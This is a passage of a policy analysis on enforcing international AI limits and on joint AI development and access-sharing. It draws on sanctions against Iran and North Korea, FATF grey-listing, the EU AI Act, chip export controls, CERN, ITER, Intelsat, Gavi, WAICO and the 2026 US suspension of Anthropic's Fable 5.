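| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals two secret nuclear sites |
| September 2005 | The IAEA board finds that Iran has broken its safeguards agreement |
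| February 2006 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions, with three further rounds by June 2010 |
| July 2015 | Iran accepts limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief |
| May 2018 | The United States withdraws from the agreement |
| June 2025 | The IAEA board again finds Iran in breach, and Israel and then the United States bomb its nuclear sites |
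| August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start the process of restoring UN sanctions |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |

The first penalty came 52 months after the secret sites became public. In that time, a developer could complete more than 50 consecutive 29-day training runs of the kind described earlier.

UN sanctions on Iran mainly restricted nuclear, missile and arms trade. In 2012 the United States and the EU added much harsher measures against Iran's oil and banks, which cut its oil exports by roughly half. The following year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions, and the negotiations moved quickly. The UN contributed by making the nuclear dispute a matter of international law and giving other governments a legal basis for adding their own measures.

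The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement included a way around the Security Council veto, known as snapback. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China.

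An AI treaty could use snapback sanctions against most countries. But they would work against the United States or China only if both agreed in advance to sanctions they could not veto, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

The greatest weakness of the Iran nuclear agreement was that nobody could hold the United States to it. When Trump withdrew in 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States then restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Large European companies left Iran, although their governments still supported the agreement. European governments set up a payment system to protect trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction.

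Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By mid-June 2025 it had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The agreement had limited it to 300 kg of material enriched to 3.67%.

The return of UN sanctions on Iran did not restore the unity of 2006 either, because Russia and China called the move invalid and said they would not recognise it. China was by far the largest buyer of Iran's oil, so its refusal mattered more than the consent of many smaller states.

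### North Korea

Enforcement went worse with North Korea, which announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions and tightened them repeatedly until December 2017. By then they covered most of the country's exports and capped its fuel imports, but North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

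In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea, which the other 13 members supported. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations. The existing sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its main way of finding out who was breaking them.

Both cases suggest that sanctions work better before a state has the capability it wants. In 2015 Iran could still trade limits on its nuclear program for sanctions relief, but North Korea already had a nuclear weapon and saw it as essential to the government's survival. An AI developer could reach a similar point in weeks, and it would still have the model if sanctions were imposed afterwards.

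### A penalty imposed by markets

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty, and it now has about 40 members. Its standards against money laundering are not legally binding, but its members and regional partners assess how well each country applies them. If a country has serious weaknesses and does not correct them in time, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees on a plan of reforms with its government.

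The task force cannot fine anyone. The pressure comes from banks and investors, which check transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid them. Banks have good reason to be careful because regulators in New York or London can fine them for handling criminal money.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select which of the many other factors that affect inflows, such as growth and interest rates, to control for.

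*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a later study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. It estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A comparison of flows just before and just after a listing showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

For a country with a GDP of $400 billion, the first estimate means a loss of about $30 billion a year, and the second means a loss of about $5 billion to $10 billion if the fall lasted a year. These figures are also harder to interpret because countries with weak controls may be losing investors for other reasons. The before-and-after comparison handles that problem better, but it misses investors who left early because they expected the listing. Even the lower figures would worry a finance minister, and the task force can exert this pressure without a Security Council vote.

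A similar list for AI would name countries that did not supervise their developers properly. Cloud companies, insurers and chip suppliers might then demand more checks from customers there. But they would need a reason to do so, such as laws that impose fines or liability for harm caused by a model they had helped to train. Without such laws, a company could ignore the list and take business from more careful competitors.

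Large states are harder to blacklist. In February 2023 the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, but it did not blacklist Russia when Ukraine asked it to. Blacklisting the United States would be harder still, because much of the blacklist's force comes from foreign banks' need for access to dollars.

### Reaching companies directly

Even the Security Council can enforce limits on companies only through national law. It can put a company on a sanctions list, as it did with Iranian firms in 2006, but governments have to freeze the company's assets.

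The European Union is the main exception. Its 27 members have transferred some of their powers to common institutions, so the European Commission can investigate a company and fine it without asking a national government to act. It has used similar powers in competition cases for decades, including against Google and other large American companies.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including documenting their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

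- demand documents and information from the developer
- test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fine may be too small to deter a frontier developer. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of $50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU, and would earn an extra $4 billion by skipping safety tests and releasing a model early. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so the company would gain even if it were certain to be caught. Losing the European market would be a much stronger deterrent, because it would cost the company $10 billion a year in sales. But the Commission would hesitate to exclude the company, because European businesses that rely on the model would suffer too.

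These powers are less than four months old and have little record so far. The EU's enforcement of its rules for online platforms gives some idea of how long such cases can take. The Commission opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States.

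The Commission has so far relied largely on cooperation. Chatham House notes that most large AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet the act's requirements on transparency, safety and security. Meta refused to sign it. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, and the visa ban suggests that the binding rules could be vulnerable too.

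The EU's authority also depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. The act does not cover military AI, and the Commission would have little power over a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research. A world body with similar powers would require the United States and China to give up far more authority than they have given up to any existing organisation.

### Who could enforce a limit against a frontier state?

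| Source of pressure | Against China | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | China can veto them | The United States can veto them |
| Access to advanced chips | Strong but declining, as China builds its own industry | Weak, because US companies design most of the chips |
| Access to foreign markets | Moderate, and weak for models that anyone can download | Moderate, if many large markets act together |
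| Resumption by the rival | The United States resumes training | China resumes training |

Access to chips is the strongest of these levers against China. The US export controls that began in October 2022 also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

But the United States adopted the controls to slow China's progress, whatever China did about safety, so they do not yet serve as a sanction for breaking an agreement. To enforce an AI limit with them, the United States would have to relax them while China complied and tighten them if it cheated. If China expected the controls to stay either way, they would give it no reason to comply. US negotiators would therefore have to offer to relax restrictions that many in Washington want to keep permanently.

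Cutting off new chips also works slowly. Suppose a state has a million advanced chips, a fifth of its working chips fail or become obsolete each year, and a banned training run needs 100,000. If the state could not buy or make replacements, its stock would take more than ten years to fall below 100,000. A chip embargo can limit how fast a state expands its computing power, but it cannot stop a run that starts next month. Blocking remote access to data centres abroad would work faster, though only against a state that relied on them.

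Smuggling weakens the controls further. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend those controls and several American measures, including an expansion of US export restrictions. A sanction against a large economy can end in a bargain that has little to do with the original violation.

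None of this binds the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips or materials that its AI industry needs, and together they could severely slow that industry. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, the Netherlands through NATO. The Dutch company ASML also uses American parts in its most advanced machines, so the United States could retaliate by stopping their production. A coalition willing to take that risk would probably form only after a major disaster.

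The remaining external threat is that the rival will resume its own training. The threat is easy to believe, and the rival needs no outside permission to carry it out, but it can be too severe for small violations. If the only response to a run 5% over the limit is to end the agreement, the other side may prefer to ignore the violation, and more may follow. The United States and China could agree in advance on smaller penalties, such as allowing the injured side one extra run of the same size. That would remove some of the violator's advantage, but it would expose every other country to two dangerous runs instead of one.

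The American government is still the most effective enforcer against an American company. Its order in June 2026 took two models away from users everywhere. Congress could write a treaty's limits into US law, with licence requirements and criminal penalties that courts would enforce against any developer. But Congress could also repeal that law, and a president could withdraw from the treaty, as Trump withdrew from the agreement with Iran.

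## Developing AI jointly and sharing access

Many proposals for governing AI include a joint project because it offers states a benefit, whereas inspections, limits and penalties require states to give something up. These proposals often combine building frontier AI jointly, which takes enormous sums and tight security, with spreading access to existing AI and the skills to use it. An organisation can do either without the other. For example, CERN builds particle accelerators for roughly 12,000 scientists from around the world, while the vaccine alliance Gavi supplies vaccines that it did not develop.

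### Six choices in a joint project

The founders of a joint project have to settle six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Members: which states join at the start, and on what terms can others follow?
2. Money: how much does each member pay, and does it pay in cash or in equipment?
3. Votes: does each member have one vote, or do votes depend on money, use or population?
4. Site: which country hosts the equipment, and could it seize it?
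5. Results: who owns the finished system, and may anyone publish it or sell access to it?
6. Security: who can handle the most sensitive parts, and what happens if a member leaks them?

Decisions about who can join and who pays limit later decisions about secrecy and voting. A project open to every state can hardly keep secrets, and a state that pays half the costs will not accept only one vote out of 193.

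| | CERN (1954) | ITER (2006) | Intelsat (1964) | Baruch Plan (1946) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Particle physics | Nuclear fusion | Communications satellites | Control of nuclear energy |
| Members | 12 European states at first, 25 by 2025 | EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia at first | Open to all states |
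| Money | Cash, by national income | EU about 45%, the others about 9% each, mostly in parts | Members invested capital and earned a return | Never settled |
| Votes | One per member | Unanimity on the main questions | By use, with 60.1% for the United States at first | Majority, with no veto over penalties |
| Site | French-Swiss border | Southern France | In orbit, with ground stations in many countries | Spread among countries |
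| Results | Published | Shared among members | Shared among members | Held by an international authority |
| Outcome | A leading laboratory for decades | Research due to start in 2034 | Global coverage in five years | The Soviet Union refused |

### CERN and ITER

The call for a "CERN for AI" began with the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). He wanted a collaboration that would share its results globally, employ scientists from many disciplines and pay for ambitious basic research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version that would train frontier models, with members sharing the cost of a very large computing cluster. One shared project might also be cheaper to secure than many separate ones.

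CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These terms helped recent enemies cooperate less than ten years after the Second World War. They would not suit frontier AI, because publishing a model's weights would make the model available to every government and criminal group. They are much better suited to safety research, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose.

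CERN is also small by the standards of the AI industry. Its members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year. In 2026, the four largest cloud companies plan to spend that much about every 18 hours.

The United States has never been a full member of CERN. It began building a larger accelerator of its own in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The US government later contributed $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The United States, the richest state, helped pay for the shared project once its own had become too expensive, but American AI companies can still afford their own projects.

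ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is the best evidence that rivals can build something together. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the idea to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the United States, China and Russia are all members today. But each member wanted work for its own industry, so about 90% of the contributions are parts instead of cash. Europe and South Korea each make sections of the same vacuum vessel, for example. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of some sections were too uneven to weld together as planned.

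In 2006 ITER's members expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion to build and to start up in 2016. ITER now plans to begin research in 2034, and the cost has passed €20 billion. Nobody can give an exact total, because members do not all disclose what their parts cost. Choosing the site was also slow, because both France and Japan wanted the reactor. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for concessions, including a fifth of the staff posts while paying about a tenth of the cost.

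### Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, avoided most of these problems. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at almost any economically useful mental task. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for AGI.

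The United States could have built the satellites alone. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other states had signed anything. The US government still chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, needed ground stations abroad, and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly.

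The voting rules gave the United States control within limits. Votes depended on each member's use of international telephone lines. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed partners with another 12.5%, so it had to persuade some Europeans. If talks on some of these decisions lasted more than 60 days, 8.5% was enough. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay a budget or a launch but not block it.

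Unlike ITER, Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment only if their bids were competitive on price and quality. It launched a satellite within a year of its founding and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. To start this quickly, members had promised to renegotiate the terms later, and from 1973 new agreements capped the US vote at 40%. Member states privatised Intelsat in 2001, after regional satellites and undersea cables had taken much of its business.

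Satellites had military uses, but they were not weapons. The closest precedent for a dangerous technology is the plan that the US representative Bernard Baruch presented to the UN in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only after the control system was working.

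The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States kept its weapons and its knowledge. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was pointless without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

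In 1946 the weaker of the two rivals refused to join. A joint project that claimed a monopoly on frontier AI would have to satisfy both the leading state and the one trying to catch up.

### Would the United States join?

Critics of joint AI projects usually start by arguing that the leading country, the United States, has no obvious need for partners. Tanner and colleagues report a UN AI panel estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China. American companies have even less reason to merge their work into a public project. Anthropic is valued at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, and a government monopoly on frontier training would threaten the business that investors paid for.

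Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) answers by offering the United States most of the control:

- The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).
- The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries and companies that joined later could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models.
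- Members would stop frontier training outside the project. One or more existing companies would do the work under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.
- Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.
- Half of the data centres would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut the centres down.

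The United States could take any ordinary decision alone. A major decision would need the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four of the other eight could block it. It would also need two thirds of the vote, but this threshold might restrain the United States much less. Only countries would vote, so if companies bought all of the shares on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68% of the vote. It could then meet the threshold alone, unless the treaty fixed its voting share at 52%.

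In return, the United States would get money, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, of which the eight other founders would pay roughly $150 billion. This is a weaker offer than Intelsat's was in 1964. American companies can reach foreign customers over the internet without the foreign ground stations that Intelsat needed, and they already buy Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips without giving foreign governments votes in return.

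Allies could also threaten to withhold those machines. Forethought says many such threats are far from likely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is close. The proposal is explicitly unfinished, and its author is more confident that someone should prepare a design for use in a crisis than that the project is a good idea.

Belfield suggests a more gradual start, in which the United States and its allies would run a pilot project and increase their investment as results came in. They would later absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then negotiate with adversaries. A pilot would show whether scientists from several countries could share a laboratory without leaks, at a stage when a failure would do little damage. It would not remove the companies' objection, which becomes serious when governments ask them to close their own programmes.

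Allies have built a dangerous technology together before. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bombs, under a 1943 agreement. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of most nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which then had to finish a bomb on its own. An allied AI project could likewise leak secrets to a rival, or one member could cut off the others. Forethought's shutdown switches guard against a member being cut off.

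An allied project would also have to move much faster than ITER. If it fixed its design at the start and finished a year late, it could lose a threefold advantage in the size of its training runs. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, a rival with newer methods could by then match it using about a third of the compute.

China's position would resemble the Soviet Union's in 1946. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder. If China agreed to stop frontier training but did not join, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and part of the 10% of shares reserved for cooperative countries. Half of that reserve would be split equally and half by population, so China would receive about 1% of all shares. If it joined, it could buy more, but the United States would still have the majority. A government with the world's second-largest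 AI industry seems unlikely to accept these terms.

### Gavi's record

Sharing access has a more encouraging history. Gavi, founded in 2000, supplies vaccines to lower-income countries. It is not an intergovernmental body, because vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation sit on its board alongside governments and UN agencies. Its method is simple:

1. Donors pledge money for about five years at a time.
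2. Governments of poorer countries apply for vaccines and pay a small part of the cost.
3. Gavi combines their orders, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, usually buys in bulk at lower prices.
4. Each country vaccinates children through its own clinics and pays more as its income rises.

In the 57 lower-income countries that Gavi tracks, the share of children who received three doses of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 59% in 2000 to about 80% in 2023. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as countries became richer, but the figure is still useful because it measures how many children were vaccinated. An AI programme would need an equally concrete measure, such as the number of countries whose own staff can test a model.

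The COVID-19 pandemic showed that a sharing scheme depends on the governments of the countries where production takes place, whatever its own members have agreed. Gavi helped to run COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme open to all countries, which aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply, and in March 2021 India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted vaccine exports to deal with its own outbreak.

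Access to AI is even less secure than access to vaccines, because a company can switch off an online model at any time, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine after a child has received it.

### UN plans for AI skills and computing

Governments put capacity-building first when the UN consulted them before the Geneva dialogue, and the UN has several plans for it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building and a report by the Secretary-General on "innovative voluntary financing options". In February 2026 Guterres asked technology companies to support a global fund of $3 billion.

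A fund of about $3 billion would equal what the largest cloud companies planned to spend every day and a half in 2026. Divided equally among the 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, it would give each about $25 million. At $30,000 per chip, that would buy each country about 800 advanced chips, with nothing left for a building, electricity or staff. The fund would do more good by paying for teachers, rented computing and better data in languages that current models handle badly.

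Groups of countries could also pool their resources in "compute coalitions", as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends. Brazil's national plan supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, and an African initiative develops models in African languages and charges for them in local currencies. These projects can reduce dependence on the two frontier states but not end it. The UN panel estimates that all other countries together have only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

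### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created an organisation for this task outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Guterres attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

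The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). These aims are broad and do not mention a shared model or computing centre.

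Xi made a more specific offer the next day, of 5,000 places for developing countries in Chinese AI training courses and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. That is an average of about 37 places for each of the 134 countries in the developing countries' bloc at the UN. That many would help a ministry with no AI specialists, though the number of places is a poor guide to what people learn or whether they stay in public service.

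*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares the proposed design of WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. WAICO would be the only one to combine membership for any state, no test of political values and a focus on development. It was also the least developed as an institution. The paper gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scores one out of five, against three for the UN's panel and dialogue. Four of the paper's five authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but it states plainly that nobody had yet settled who would fund WAICO or who would make its decisions.

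They wrote in June, before the signing. WAICO now has a founding agreement and founding members, so it would score higher. The questions about money and votes matter most, because China is the only member that builds frontier AI. If China also pays most of the budget, the other members may find it hard to refuse what it wants.

Some governments are avoiding choosing between the United States and China. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and its president praised China's leadership at the launch. Tanner and colleagues note that three weeks before the launch, Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of 24 signatories that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

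### The suspension of June 2026

The US order that cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave other governments a practical reason to avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

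| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the order, and the EU loses its access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Anthropic discusses Mythos access for foreign partners with the government |

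Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a version with extra safeguards. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The letter containing the order gave no details, so foreign governments could not judge whether the order was justified.

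National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects the order to encourage governments to build their own AI. He counts 46 countries already funding about 135 such projects, but many of these must have begun before June, so the count does not measure the order's effect.

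This short episode is good evidence that a contract with a developer does not protect a customer from the developer's government. The EU lost its access within days without having broken any rule. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the US government then restored Mythos to American organisations first. The episode does little to show that Washington uses access to punish its allies, since the order treated all foreigners alike.

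At the G7 summit that month, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, warns that Washington could withdraw this access at will. Votes in a joint project would give allies more protection. The United States might gain too if it wants to sell AI abroad, because foreign buyers have to trust that the supply will continue.

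Open models also protect users, because no government can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded. This is an advantage of the Chinese models that many countries use. But the hospital still needs chips to run the model, and its copy will fall behind unless the developer keeps releasing new versions.

### Which task suits universal membership?

A body open to all countries, such as the UN, is well suited to teaching AI skills. Every country can benefit, a country that learns little does not harm the others, and small states are more likely to trust training that does not tie them to the United States or China. The UN can begin without the consent of either of those two countries, although it needs donors.

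If governments build frontier AI jointly at all, a small group is better suited to it. The work needs money, chips and secrecy, and most of the UN's 193 members would contribute little money and few chips while making secrecy harder. Forethought's comparison rates a UN-led project as more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible.

How widely a finished model can safely be shared depends on what it can do. A universal body could arrange cheap access to a translation model for everyone. Sharing a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos 5 does is riskier, because one careless or hostile recipient could endanger all the others. Sharing nuclear technology went wrong in this way. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test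 in 1974.

Even for powerful models, a universal body could make access more dependable. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill a typical large power reactor, for states that comply with safeguards but lose their supply for political reasons. An AI equivalent could store tested models, perhaps a year or two behind the frontier, in data centres in several neutral countries. A hospital system that lost its usual supplier could then switch to one of these older models. The developers and their governments would have to agree in advance not to recall the stored copies, and the US government would be less likely to agree during a crisis.
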